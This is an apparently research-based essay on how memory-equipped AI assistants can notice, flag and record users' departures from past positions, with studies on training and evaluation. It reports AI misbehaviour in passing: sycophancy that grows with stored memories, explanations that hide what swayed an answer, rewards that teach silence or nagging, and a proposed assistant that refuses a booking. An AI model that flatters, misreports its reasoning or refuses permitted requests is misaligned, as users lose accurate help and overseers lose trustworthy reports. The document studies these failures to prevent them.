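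The researchers turned these accounts into Reconsider, a set of instructions that a model receives along with the user's message and history. The model makes five checks on each remembered item, in order:

1. *Validity*: whose information is it, how old is it, and does it still hold?
2. *Boundary and permission*: may the model use it now?
3. *Marginal value*: would the reply be worse without it?
4. *Present justification*: why is this the right moment?
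5. *Scope*: does the memory support everything the reply would draw from it?

An item that fails one check can't make up for it by passing another. The model then either ignores the item, lets it shape the answer without mentioning it, mentions it, or first asks a question that is easy to decline and doesn't reveal what the memory contains.

The checks give a sensible result for the iced drink. The user has explicitly said what they want today, which overrides the stored preference, so the companion should just suggest something iced. A resolution is harder to handle. A user who asks to schedule one Sunday call hasn't explicitly dropped the rule, so the resolution may pass the validity check. Whether to mention it then depends on marginal value and present justification, which the instructions leave to the model's judgement.

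### Testing Reconsider

The researchers wrote 80 scenarios and had five models (versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek) answer each one twice, once with Reconsider and once with a few basic instructions. Two AI judges, GPT-6 Pro and Fable 5.1, compared the 400 pairs of replies without being told which reply used Reconsider.

| Judge | Preferred Reconsider | Preferred the basic instructions | Could not choose | Net margin (points) |
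|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Pro | 36.5% | 21.3% | 42.3% | +15.3 |
| Fable 5.1 | 50.8% | 28.0% | 21.3% | +22.8 |

The judges often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.34, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Even when both chose a winner, they chose the same one only 68% of the time. Only Gemini and DeepSeek clearly improved according to both judges. For GPT's replies, one judge leaned towards the basic instructions and the other towards Reconsider. In a separate rating task, each judge was relatively generous to models from its own company.

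Reconsider also contains general advice about conversation, which might explain some of its advantage. To check this, the researchers removed only the memory instructions and compared the full and reduced versions on DeepSeek and Claude. The full version won by 5.6 points with one judge and 7.5 with the other. On the same two models, it had beaten the basic instructions by about 22 and 20 points, so perhaps a third of the gain came from the advice on memory. This estimate is rough because the researchers generated new replies for this comparison and the margins are small enough to be due to chance.

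No people rated the replies. The scenarios also came from the interviews that had shaped the instructions, which favours Reconsider. The study is therefore weak evidence that the procedure works, but the users' complaints are still a good guide to what an assistant should avoid.

In one test scenario, a user who had just finished an exam wanted ideas for celebrating. With the basic instructions, DeepSeek suggested putting aside the sleeplessness and the worries about failing, which brought them up again. An assistant would make the same mistake if it promised not to mention someone's Sunday rule.

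In the other scenario, a user said that "that thing" was keeping them awake, and the history contained both a delayed project and a lease renewal. With Reconsider, Grok said it couldn't guess and asked the user to explain. Both judges preferred the reply that offered the two possibilities, which suggests that too much discretion can make a question useless.

### Choosing between silence, a question and a reminder

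The assistant should not mention the contradiction when asked for the rent-control essay, because the user almost certainly knows what they are asking for. It should also say nothing when the request itself shows that the change is deliberate, as in "We've switched to MongoDB, so please write the function for that."

An assistant can also *adapt quietly*, using the record without mentioning it, as when it answers the user's old objection in the rent-control essay. This is fine as long as the user still gets what they asked for. If the assistant quietly wrote PostgreSQL code instead of what the user requested, it would be acting on a guess about what they intended.

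*Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026), a paper about AI agents that work from audio, gives a formula for when an agent can act on such a guess instead of asking. If a question would settle the matter, the agent should act only when its confidence is above 1 − κ / (G + C), where κ is the burden of asking, G the benefit of acting correctly and C the harm of acting wrongly. Suppose a question takes a quarter of a minute of the user's time, the right code saves five minutes and the wrong code wastes twenty. The assistant would have to be 99% sure before swapping databases without asking. For a layout preference, where a correct guess saves a minute and a wrong one wastes half a minute, it would have to be 83% sure. Users don't always answer clearly, which lowers the threshold, but it stays close to 100% when a mistake would be serious.

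A *neutral question* such as "Does Sunday suit you?" works when the user probably knows about the conflict and may want an opening to raise it themselves, as in motivational interviewing. *Stating the earlier position* is better when the user has probably forgotten it, as with the database.

A *warning before an irreversible act* is the only one of these options that justifies a delay. Writing a MongoDB function destroys nothing, so the assistant can hand it over with a remark. If the user then asks it to delete the old orders table, which the payments still refer to, the assistant should explain what would break and wait for confirmation. If the user is away during a long task, the assistant can finish the steps that are easy to undo and leave the deletion for later. An invitation to a client is only partly reversible, because the user can cancel the call but can't unsend the message.

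Kim and colleagues describe a more forceful ideal, an assistant that refuses the unsuitable restaurant booking and suggests an alternative. Suggesting another restaurant is helpful, but refusing goes too far, because the companion might have agreed to eat beforehand, or the restaurant might have promised a different dish. The assistant need only say that the menu doesn't suit the companion and ask whether to book anyway. It has even less reason to refuse when a request conflicts only with the user's own earlier wishes.

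### Good and bad wordings

| Situation | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| A: MongoDB code for the shop | "Here's the MongoDB function. In April you put the shop's orders in PostgreSQL so it could reject orders without a customer. Would you like a PostgreSQL version?" | "This contradicts your earlier decision. Are you sure you've thought it through?" |
| B: Sunday call, no request for reminders | "Does Sunday suit you, or shall I offer Monday?" | "This would be your third Sunday call since you promised to stop." |
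| B: Sunday call, after "Hold me to this" | "You asked me to remind you: 'no work calls on Sundays'. Shall I offer Monday, or book it anyway?" | "You told me not to let you do this, so I haven't booked it." |
| C: Rent-control essay | The essay, with no remark | "Interesting! You used to be against rent control." |
| C: Letter beginning "As someone who has always supported rent control" | "In February you wrote that you were 'leaning against strict rent caps', so you may want to change 'always'." | "That isn't true. You opposed rent control in February." |

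The better versions address the task and give the user a fact they can act on. The database remark includes the reason for the old decision, so the user can judge whether that reason still applies. The worse versions comment on the person, and some treat a record as proof of what the user thinks.

Whether to quote or paraphrase depends partly on the kind of position. In the flossing study, Cox and colleagues found that people rated the chatbot as more engaging and intelligent when it quoted or paraphrased their answers. One person who got only a general reference to the previous week said they "had no idea what I said". Another liked seeing their exact words because it reminded them that they had agreed to try a strategy. The researchers suggest quoting statements that resemble a contract with oneself, which would include the Sunday resolution.

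For opinions, quoting the user also keeps their hedges, such as "leaning". A paraphrase is usually enough for a database decision, because it can be checked against the project files. If the assistant has only a summary, it should say so: "My notes have the shop on PostgreSQL, but they may be out of date."

### When to say it

A remark has to come early enough to be useful, but preferably not in the middle of a thought. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026), 15 professional programmers spent five days using an assistant that offered unrequested suggestions about code quality. At natural breaks, such as just after saving finished work to the project's history, they engaged with 52% of the suggestions. In the middle of a task, such as just after rejecting an edit by the AI, they dismissed 62%.

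Timing may not explain the whole difference, since someone who has just rejected an AI's edit has other reasons to ignore its next idea. The suggestions also concerned improvements that could wait. If the web-shop owner is about to set up a MongoDB server, waiting for a natural break could mean speaking too late. The assistant should include the remark with the function, before the user runs it. For the Sunday call, it should ask before the invitation goes out.

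Writers in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) judged timing in a similar way. They thought help was well timed when it matched what they were trying to do at that moment. A pause could mean that they were stuck or only that they had finished a sentence. Suggestions felt less intrusive to them when they appeared at the edge of the screen and faded away. A small, fading marker would suit minor departures, such as a change in how a project's files are named, but a warning about lost orders should stay visible until the user has read it.

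LookOut, the 1999 scheduling program, adjusted its timing to the user. Horvitz had found that people spent more time reading longer emails before they wanted help with the calendar, so the program waited longer to offer it. If the user ignored the offer, LookOut's animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

### Say it once and accept the answer

A trial of a career-advice chatbot based on GPT-4o suggests that repeating a question can do harm. Young adults spent four days thinking about their career plans, either with the chatbot or by answering nearly the same questions in a written survey. Those who used the chatbot ended up slightly less committed to their plans and slightly more doubtful. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026) analysed 17,930 turns of conversation to find out why.

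In the larger of the trial's two studies, the agent repeatedly asked people to settle on a goal or a next step. About 15% of the time, people said they didn't know or tried to combine the options instead of deciding. The agent almost always asked again. Just over half of these exchanges then ended in a commitment, but people worded these commitments less firmly than any others (3.8 on a five-point scale of certainty, compared with about 4.3). People who were asked to decide more often also reported more doubt at the end (a standardized coefficient of 0.25), even after the researchers controlled for their initial doubt.

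That link doesn't prove that the pressure caused the doubt. Hesitant people got more questions and might have ended up doubtful anyway. The smaller study had a similar result, but it could easily be due to chance. The agent was also asking people to make decisions, whereas a flag prompts them to reconsider one. Still, someone who gives in at the second reminder about Sunday may be no more convinced than the people who gave in to the agent.

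The assistant should therefore do the task, make its remark once and accept the reply. If the user answers "I know, book it anyway", a good response is "Booked for Sunday at three". Adding "I hope you still get some rest" would reopen the subject. If the user ignores the remark and carries on, the assistant should treat that as an answer for this task.

The assistant can raise a contradiction again if something important has changed. A user who dismissed the remark about PostgreSQL may not realize that deleting the orders table will break the payments, so a warning gives them new information. A user who asked to be held to a resolution has also agreed to more than one reminder.

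A "once per task" rule is practical because a developer can count the remarks. Nepal and colleagues found that the career agent mostly kept to a limit on reply length but challenged people in only about 1% of its turns, although its instructions asked for gently challenging questions. An instruction to be "tactful about past decisions" could fail the same way without anyone noticing.

### Updating the record afterwards

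How the assistant should update the record depends on the user's reply.

| The user replies | What the assistant should do with the record |
|---|---|
| "Oh, I forgot. PostgreSQL, please." | Keep the decision as it is |
| "We moved to MongoDB last week." | Mark the old decision as replaced, with the date |
| "This is for a different project." | Keep the decision and note which project it covers |
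| "Just this once." | Keep the resolution and record a single exception |
| "I've dropped that rule." | Mark the resolution as ended and stop reminding the user |
| "I never said that." | Show the original words if they exist; correct or delete the entry if it is wrong |
| Nothing | Leave the position unchanged, but don't repeat the remark during this task |

"Sunday's fine" could mean this Sunday or every Sunday, so the assistant should book the call and leave the resolution in place unless the user says they have dropped it. If the user says, "Sundays don't matter to me any more", the assistant should believe them. It can add "I'll remove the Sunday rule", so that a user who didn't mean to go that far can object.

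The system also has to stop later updates from undoing the user's answer. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (2026) describes software that infers people's goals from how they use their computers and lets them correct the results. The software labels each goal that a user has confirmed, edited, locked or rejected, and instructs the model not to recreate rejected ones. Ordinary program code also prevents the model from renaming, merging or deleting a goal that the user has edited or locked, even if the model doesn't follow its instructions. A memory system could protect "the user ended this resolution in June" in the same way, so that a nightly summary of old chats doesn't bring the resolution back.

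One change may affect other entries. If the shop has moved to MongoDB, notes about backups, payments and the check for missing customers may also be out of date. Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Commit*, studied how people deal with such conflicts. Their tool, SemanticCommit, searches a list of earlier pieces of information for anything that may conflict with a new one. It highlights clear conflicts in red and ambiguous ones in pink, and explains each. In one example, an AI's notes say that a student admires the investor Warren Buffett. Buffett is a well-known critic of cryptocurrency, so when the student takes it up, the tool highlights that note.

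Twelve people tried both SemanticCommit and Canvas, an editor in ChatGPT that can rewrite a whole document on request. With each tool, they added three new facts to a list of 30 items, which was either a plan for a computer game or an AI's notes about someone's finances. When using SemanticCommit, six people always checked for conflicts before changing anything, and five always let the AI propose changes first, then reviewed them. Nine said that SemanticCommit gave them more control. Tasks took an average of 5 minutes 41 seconds with SemanticCommit and 4 minutes 7 seconds with Canvas, but people didn't report a significantly higher workload with SemanticCommit.

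These results come from a small study in which people edited invented lists, so they may not show how much effort someone would put into their own assistant's memory. But they suggest that an assistant should show what a change will affect before rewriting anything. After the user confirms the move to MongoDB, the assistant could say, "Three other notes are based on using PostgreSQL. Do you want to look at them?"

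In earlier pilot tests, Vaithilingam and colleagues found that all the users preferred too many warnings to too few. They thought a missed conflict was catastrophic, whereas they could skim past a false one. Their preference is compatible with avoiding false flags in conversation, because they had sat down to look for conflicts and an extra warning hardly interrupted them. In terms of the rule, C and k were both small. An assistant can therefore list doubtful conflicts when someone is reviewing their records, but not mention them when that person is trying to book a call.

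However, even when an assistant flags many conflicts, the notes it leaves unflagged may contain others. Five of the twelve participants skipped some items that SemanticCommit hadn't highlighted. Canvas failed to find any conflict in 18 cases, and in half of them people accepted the result without checking further. A review screen should therefore show which notes the assistant searched and keep the unmarked ones visible.

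## Training a model to do this

A developer can put rules about flagging contradictions in the instructions that a model receives with every message. But models follow such instructions inconsistently, so a developer who wants reliable behaviour will probably have to train the model. Training involves choosing examples and deciding which replies to reward, and the usual ways of doing both suit this task poorly.

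### What raters can't see

Much of an assistant's training relies on comparisons. A person reads a request with two replies and picks the better one. A *reward model* learns to predict these choices, and the assistant then learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

Suppose a rater gets the request for a MongoDB function from example A. Both replies contain good code, and one adds that the shop keeps its orders in PostgreSQL. The rater hasn't seen the April conversation, so the remark may look irrelevant or made up. The rater can reasonably pick the other reply, but after thousands of such choices the model learns to leave such remarks out. Showing raters the history would help, but months of chats take a long time to read, and few users would want strangers reading theirs. Users who rate their own chats know the history, but someone who just wanted the Sunday call booked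 may mark down a reply that mentions the resolution.

Raters' general liking for agreement seems to be a smaller problem than the information they lack. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three public collections of comparisons. In one, HH-RLHF, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable in 24.9%. In another, Community Alignment, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%, and most pairs were equally agreeable. Some of the preference for agreement is also justified, because users are often right. These figures don't measure how raters treat a reminder of something the user said months ago.

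Models already tend to approve of what people do. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

### How memory changes sycophancy

To notice a departure, a model needs the user's record in its context window. Unfortunately, having that record tends to make models more sycophantic.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 US college students use a chatbot for two weeks. They then tested five models on ten personal conflicts, adapted from online posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Adding a memory profile based on a student's chats raised the rate of sycophantic replies by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini.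 Adding the full chats raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points. The profiles came with an instruction to personalize the answer, which may explain part of the difference. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either.

In the study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, giving models a one-paragraph profile of the user raised unwarranted agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. A profile of someone else made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, so some recent models seem largely unaffected.

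Resistance in one test doesn't guarantee it in another. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Writer tested what happens when a memory system stores a user's mistake. They generated conversations in which a user expressed a plausible misconception about science, medicine or morals. They then asked the model a related question, giving it either the old conversation or a memory system's notes on it. They measured how often the model switched from an answer it had got right without any history to the one the user's misconception favoured.

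On moral questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this 1.6% of the time when given the full conversation and 40.2% when given notes from a system called Mem0. The notes averaged 47 tokens, about two sentences, and they kept the user's claim but usually dropped the assistant's objections. The effect was much smaller on science and medicine, where GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.1% to 3.5%. However, *MemSyco-Bench* found that a misleading memory cut one model's accuracy on factual questions from 56.1% to 40.2%.

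Bensal and colleagues also tried three fixes for Mem0 on the moral questions. Warning the model that memories might be mistaken reduced the switching rate from 41.0% to 26.5%. Including the assistant's side of the conversation reduced it to 20.3%, and replacing the notes with a prose summary of both sides reduced it to 12.8%.

The second fix would be risky in a system that flags departures from past positions. The researchers labelled the assistant's turns as the user's to get them into memory, and Mem0 typically recorded the misconception and its correction as one conflicting view held by the user. An assistant reading that note could accuse the user of contradicting themselves when the user and the assistant had disagreed.

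These studies suggest that training has to prevent two opposite errors. A model may go along with the current request and ignore the conflict, or it may treat the user's past position as correct and defend it. Rewarding the model for flagging contradictions more often would reduce the first error but could make the second worse.

### Building matched cases

A developer can write invented histories instead of using real people's. Groups of cases that differ in a single fact are the most useful, because the model has to base its reply on that fact rather than on the mere mention of two databases.

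In each case below, the assistant has a saved note that the shop uses PostgreSQL, and in June the user asks for a function that saves orders to MongoDB.

| What happened | The fact that differs | Target reply | What to do with the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user forgot | The April chat confirms the note, and nothing later bears on it | The function, then "The shop's orders are in PostgreSQL. Would you like a version for that instead?" | Keep it |
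| The user changed their mind | In May the user wrote, "We've moved the shop to MongoDB" | The function, with no remark | Mark the decision as replaced in May |
| The user spoke in another context | The April chat was about a client's shop | The function, with no remark | Add whose shop it was |
| The system misrecorded the decision | In April the assistant suggested PostgreSQL, but the user chose MongoDB | The function, with no remark | Correct the note |

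The model must be able to find the fact that differs between cases. If the user moved to MongoDB without telling the assistant, the case would look the same as the first row, and a different target reply would only train the model to guess. The first row's reply ends in a question because it has to suit both a user who has switched without saying so and one who hasn't switched.

Three of the cases get the same reply, but the model still has to tell them apart to update the record. *PreCoMem* includes a prompt that separates a "Correction", where the old memory was wrong, from an "Update", where it was true until something changed. A system that confuses the two may delete a decision the user really made, or keep one they never made as part of their history. The set should include many misrecorded cases, since Dash and colleagues found that some of ChatGPT's memories were not directly grounded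 in what users had provided.

The developer should also remove accidental clues. If only the second case contains a message from May, the model may learn to stay silent whenever one appears, so the other histories should include unrelated messages from May too.

A fifth version could leave out the April decision. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MemoProAgent*, made 150 such cases to test assistants that watch video through a user's glasses and offer reminders. They removed the memory that justified a reminder, so the only correct response was silence. Training on such cases would also discourage models from confirming memories that don't exist, an error that *OP-Bench* (2026) tests for.

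The other two examples need their own target replies. For the Sunday call, the first version should end with a neutral question about the day. For the rent-control essay, every version should contain only the essay. Without these targets, the model may learn to comment on any unexplained mismatch.

Training on pairs doesn't always work. For *The Price of Agreement*, Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open model on finance questions, each with and without a misleading note about the user's preferences. On a separate test with such notes in the prompts, training raised the model's accuracy only from 36% to 38%. The original model scored 79% without the notes. A longer training run on more than the 1,000 examples used here might do better, but a developer shouldn't assume that a model will learn the distinction just because the examples contain it.

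### A reward that can teach silence

After learning from examples, a model can practise on new cases and receive a score for each reply. Suppose a correct flag scores +1, a missed or false flag scores −1, and correct silence scores 0. Suppose also that in 5% of cases, the user has departed from a past position without noticing and would want to know.

In 1,000 cases, a model that never flags anything misses all 50 real departures and scores −50. The detector from the earlier base-rate example, with 90% sensitivity and specificity, gains 45 points for correct flags but loses 5 for missed departures and 95 for false flags. Its total of −55 is slightly worse than the score for never flagging. With 98% specificity, it loses only 19 points for false flags and scores +21.

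| Behaviour | Average score, 5% real departures | Average score, 25% real departures |
|---|---|---|
| Never flags | −0.050 | −0.250 |
| Always flags | −0.900 | −0.500 |
| 90% sensitivity, 90% specificity | −0.055 | +0.125 |
| 90% sensitivity, 98% specificity | +0.021 | +0.185 |

So a model that is bad at detecting departures learns to stay silent. If p is the chance that a particular departure is real and unnoticed, flagging it scores p − (1 − p) on average and staying silent scores −p. Flagging is therefore better only when p is above one third, and just under a third (32%) of the weaker detector's flags are right.

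This reward won't necessarily make a model silent about every contradiction, because the model may be more confident about some kinds than others. It could learn to mention database mismatches but say nothing when a user goes against a resolution, which might be reasonable. But a developer who sees few complaints could mistake the model's silence for tact when the model can't distinguish a lapse from a change of mind.

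Penalizing missed flags more heavily teaches the model to flag contradictions but doesn't make its flags more accurate. At −3 for each missed flag, permanent silence scores −0.150 and the weaker detector scores −0.065, so training favors the detector even though it still raises 95 false flags for every 45 correct ones. It would be better to improve the record and the checks first, and to use the heavier penalty only where a missed flag does more harm.

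The right-hand column shows a second problem. One of the four matched cases contains a real departure, and at that 25% rate the weaker detector scores well. A model trained only on these cases would learn to point out departures too often for ordinary use. Adding 16 ordinary requests to each group of four would lower the rate to 5%.

Experiments on group conversations support training a model on examples with the same share of interventions as it will meet in use. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained models to decide when an assistant should join a discussion. Joining was right at about 13% of moments. One form of fine-tuning made a model's decisions worse only when interventions were more common in the training examples than in use. Fu and colleagues similarly match the penalties for false alarms and misses in training to those in operation.

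Models can also get stuck in silence. In *When2Speak* (Nama, Mendi and colleagues, 2026), models fine-tuned on similar conversations missed about half of the moments when they should have spoken. Rewards that treated missed moments and unneeded replies differently cut this to around 20%. A common training method has the model write several replies to the same prompt and learn from the differences in their scores. If every reply is silent, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing, even if that score is low. *CoPlay* (2026), a system for training game companions, addresses this by adding a penalty when all the replies are silent at a moment that requires speech.

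### Prompts, principles and later endorsement

Prompting is the cheapest method and the easiest to change, but it may not get a model to judge well when to speak. In Mendi and Bent's test, GPT-4o missed at least 94% of the moments when it should have spoken. GPT-5.1 missed fewer but interrupted at 47% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, and at 73% when the researchers told it to reason first. Changing the prompt evidently didn't fix the problem, although these models are old and the conversations were artificial.

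Giving a model the right memories can help more than training it. In Zeng and colleagues' test, GPT-5.3-Chat gave a suitable reminder 96% of the time when it received the relevant memory at the right moment. Its score fell to 38% when it had to choose the moment, and to 15% when it had to work from retrieved memories. A system that searched memory better and filtered the results raised an open model's score from 7% to 37.5% without training. Reinforcement learning then added about five percentage points. A developer whose assistant misses the PostgreSQL decision should therefore check whether the model ever received it before trying to train better judgement.

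Training on written principles can make an assistant apply a rule more consistently. The developer describes how to flag a contradiction well, another model scores replies against that description, and the assistant learns from the scores. The wording matters a great deal because a kind-sounding principle may lead the judging model to reward agreement. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus turn "user-centricity" into grading criteria, the criteria included rewarding replies that "treat the user as the authority on their own situation". That suits a user who has said they've changed their mind, but it would also reward saying nothing to someone who has forgotten which database their shop uses.

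The researchers trained a small model on criteria for 20 such values, and on versions that favoured the opposite of each value. Unwarranted agreement averaged 39.9% with the first set and 36.9% with the second. They had picked values likely to show this effect, and randomly chosen values moved agreement in both directions. The result is therefore a reason to word principles carefully, but not to give up on them. Before training, a developer can run the judge on the matched cases and check whether it prefers the target reply in every version.

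The third option is to ask users later whether they were glad of a flag. This comes closest to measuring whether the flag served its purpose, since a user who was irritated at first may be grateful a few days later. But users can't rate flags they never received. To learn about missed flags, a developer would have to withhold some at random and later ask users whether they would have wanted them. This is acceptable when the contradiction is about a file name, but not when it is about to make a database lose orders.

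Later answers are also hard to interpret. Someone who cancelled a call because of a reminder may praise the reminder to justify the decision, and someone who ignored it may call it useless for the same reason. According to *RegimeCouncil* (2026), a late complaint shows that acting on a stored fact did harm, but not whether that fact alone has changed or much of the record is out of date. For software, the developer can instead check what happened, such as whether the user replaced the MongoDB function. For resolutions, endorsement is probably worth collecting as a check on training, but it is too easy to influence to serve as the main reward.

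A sensible order is to supply the right record, write specific principles, train on matched examples and only then use rewards. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar sequence to train a model that reminds another AI agent of facts during long tasks. The reminder model first learned to imitate a prompted model, with "no intervention" as an explicit choice, and then practised with rewards. In tests with prompted models, selective reminders worked better than constant ones. The case for restraint should be stronger when the reminders go to people, because people, unlike AI agents, get annoyed.

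### Habits the model can pick up by accident

If every correct flag earns +1, a model can earn +3 by mentioning the Sunday resolution three times. To discourage nagging, the developer should score the whole task and give credit for a flag only once. Zeng and colleagues count a reminder as fully successful only if the assistant speaks exactly once, at the right time and with the right content. If the user has asked for repeated reminders, the scoring should follow that request instead.

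A principle such as "care about the user's wellbeing" can lead to moralizing, because a judging model may score a short lecture as caring. The training set should therefore include examples in which users had resolved to work as well as examples in which they had resolved to rest, with matching target replies. The judge should mark down any sentence that evaluates the user, even when the reminder is correct.

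Raters who do see the user's history may create a different problem by rewarding replies that mention it. A reply that brings up the user's shop, their sister and last year's holiday looks more attentive than one that just provides the function they asked for. The training set therefore needs cases where the best reply uses a memory without mentioning it, and cases where the memory is irrelevant to the request.

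Selective quotation is harder to catch. If the reward depends on whether users change course or later approve, a model may learn to quote whichever of their old remarks is most persuasive. One training case could include both the March resolution and the later remark in favour of Sunday calls. A reply that quotes only one should lose points, and the judge needs the full record to notice the omission.

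A model's explanation isn't a reliable way to tell whether a user's old remarks swayed its answer. Zhao and colleagues fed misleading user preferences to models through a simulated memory tool. In 95% of its wrong answers on one finance test, GPT-5.2 didn't acknowledge the preferences' influence. Many of those answers would have been wrong anyway, since the model also failed a third of the questions without the preferences. Even so, a developer who wants to know whether an old remark swayed the model should remove the remark, run the same request again and compare the replies.

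## Testing whether a model does it well

A developer who has trained a model to point out when users depart from their past positions still needs to test whether it does so at the right moments. Several existing tests cover part of this, but they have different standards for a good reply, and a model can do well on some of them without ever mentioning a past position.

### What the memory tests reward

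*PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests models on conversation histories written for 1,000 invented users, who mostly reveal their preferences in passing while asking for help with emails or translations. Some preferences change. For example, a user who likes vegetarian recipes takes up a fitness routine and starts asking for high-protein meals. The model must either pick the one reply out of four that suits the user's current preference or write its own, which three AI judges compare with that preference.

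A model that suggests high-protein meals passes. Mentioning the vegetarian recipes earns no credit, so the test can't distinguish a model that noticed the change from one that only followed the latest message. Silent updating is usually right for tastes in food, but it would be wrong for someone who had asked the assistant to hold them to a resolution. The researchers also used these answers as rewards to train a small model, which then outscored GPT-5-Chat. A developer who did the same would be training a model to update silently.

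An assistant that mistakes a friend's opinion for the user's own could flag a contradiction that doesn't exist. The OpenAI models in the study, which are now old, scored only 17.5% when they had to tell other people's preferences from the user's, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

*SubtleMemory* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) rewards almost the opposite behaviour. The researchers scattered related facts through ten histories, averaging 236 conversations each, and wrote 1,522 questions that depend on how the facts fit together. When two facts contradict each other, an answer is correct only if it leaves the conflict unresolved, usually by asking the user to clarify.

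In one case, an invented user called Julian unwinds with nature documentaries according to one conversation, but according to another he finds them boring and never chooses them. The assistant has to fill in a hotel's media-preference card. It should hold off on sending it and ask whether to include nature documentaries. GPT-5.4 did so when it had the original conversations. With notes from the memory system MemOS, it left the documentaries off and marked the card as ready to send. With Mem0, it wrote that there were no remembered media preferences.

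| What GPT-5.4 had to work from | Facts that add up | Facts for different times or settings | Facts that contradict each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 60% | 84% | 50% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 84% | 46% |
| EverMemOS | 65% | 85% | 37% |
| OpenClaw's own memory | 60% | 82% | 26% |
| The original conversations | 83% | 95% | 69% |

Even with the original conversations, GPT-5.4 mishandled almost a third of the contradictions. These scores also overstate how well the model does, because the researchers gave it detailed instructions to look for conflicts and ask about them. With softer guidance on one of the ten histories, GPT-5.4's score on contradictions fell from 81% to 64%, and that of gpt-oss-120b, a smaller OpenAI model, fell from 42% to 11%.

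Asking isn't always right, though. In an example from the paper, a user prefers Japanese minimalist interiors for her apartment, then "no longer wants" them and prefers a maximalist vintage style. Wang and colleagues say the agent should ask for clarification, but that would flag a conflict she has already resolved. Their instructions to the models let an explicit update settle a conflict, so the example may be a mistake. Still, under the grading in *PersonaMem-v2*, a model would pass if it used the vintage style without asking, so a developer who used both tests could end up rewarding contradictory behaviour.

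*OP-Bench* measures excessive use of memory, with 1,700 questions that test for irrelevant personal references, sycophancy and repetition. Adding memory lowered models' scores by 26% to 61%. The models without any memory did best, so an assistant that never flagged a contradiction could score very well. The researchers therefore paired the benchmark with a separate test of recall.

Their measure of repetition, the average similarity between a model's whole replies to different questions, would miss a lot of nagging. If an assistant adds the same sentence about Sundays to a recipe, a travel plan and a cover letter, the three replies are still mostly different.

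A newer test, *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), could even penalize a good flag. It automatically fails replies that rely on outdated preferences or use "creepy framing", such as "I know you like X". Those rules are sensible for recommendations, but a judge applying them literally might fail "In April you put the shop's orders in PostgreSQL", because it openly cites a position that the new request contradicts. A developer should exempt remarks that bring up the old position only to ask whether it still holds.

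### OpenAI's Model Spec evaluations

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI measures whether its models follow the Model Spec. The test has 596 prompts covering 225 clauses. GPT-5 Thinking grades each reply from 1 to 7 using a short rubric, and a reply counts as compliant if the median of five grades is 6 or 7. GPT-5.4 Thinking complied 87% of the time, compared with 72% for the older GPT-4o.

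We can learn very little from that figure about how well a model flags contradictions, because OpenAI reports a total and a score for each top-level section of the Spec, but no separate score for "Highlight possible misalignments". The sample output in the instructions for OpenAI's *Model Spec Evals* also has just five section scores and a total. However, the software can run selected sections or clauses, so a developer could probably test this guideline alone.

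The result would be rough, because 596 prompts over 225 clauses is fewer than three per clause. OpenAI sampled 20 replies to each prompt, but that only shows how consistently a model handles those few situations. The prompts are also short conversations about simple, everyday situations, so they can hardly test memory that spans months. And they date from March, before the October rewrite added a section on memory.

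*SpecEval* (2025) used AI judges to test models against the published guidelines of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, one guideline at a time, and found consistent gaps between the guidelines and the models' behaviour. An OpenAI study of grading criteria written by members of the public includes the heading "Highlight possible misalignments", so some material for a dedicated test may already exist.

### Designing a better test

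The test should use subjects that were absent from training. Otherwise the model may have learned only that PostgreSQL and MongoDB don't mix. Suppose a user who organizes a choir's concerts decided in February to sell at most 120 tickets, because that is the hall's fire limit. In May they ask the assistant to put 150 tickets on sale. The developer can write four versions of the history:

- Nothing else has happened, and the user has forgotten the limit.
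- In April the user wrote that the concert had moved to a larger hall.
- The limit was for the Christmas concert, and this one is somewhere else.
- The user wrote 210, but the system stored 120.

The assistant should flag the contradiction only in the version where the user has forgotten the limit. A fifth version could leave out the limit altogether, as in the training set. Other histories should show the user changing gradually. *PreCoMem* includes a test set for this called DiMoBench, which checks whether a memory system adapts to slow changes without overreacting to one-off remarks.

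The two kinds of error should be measured separately. The *missed-flag rate* is the share of real, unnoticed departures that the model doesn't mention. The *false-flag rate* is the share of all other cases that it flags. A single accuracy figure would hide the difference, since a model that never flags anything would score 75% by getting three of the four versions right.

Real departures are rare in ordinary use, so both rates can look good even when most flags are wrong. The results should therefore include the share of flags that would be correct at a realistic rate of departures.

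The developer should also score what the assistant says and does:

| What to score | How to score it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of quotation | A program compares the quoted words and date with the original message. A judge checks that the remark keeps any hedges and conditions, and includes later remarks that qualify it. |
| Tone | People who don't know which model wrote the remark mark any sentence that passes judgement on the user. |
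| Task completion | A program runs the code, or checks that the right number of tickets is ready for sale. |
| Acceptance of the answer | A simulated user replies, "I know, go ahead." The assistant should carry out the request without reopening the subject, and update the record correctly. |

Averaging these scores would be a mistake, because a tactful remark doesn't make up for code that fails.

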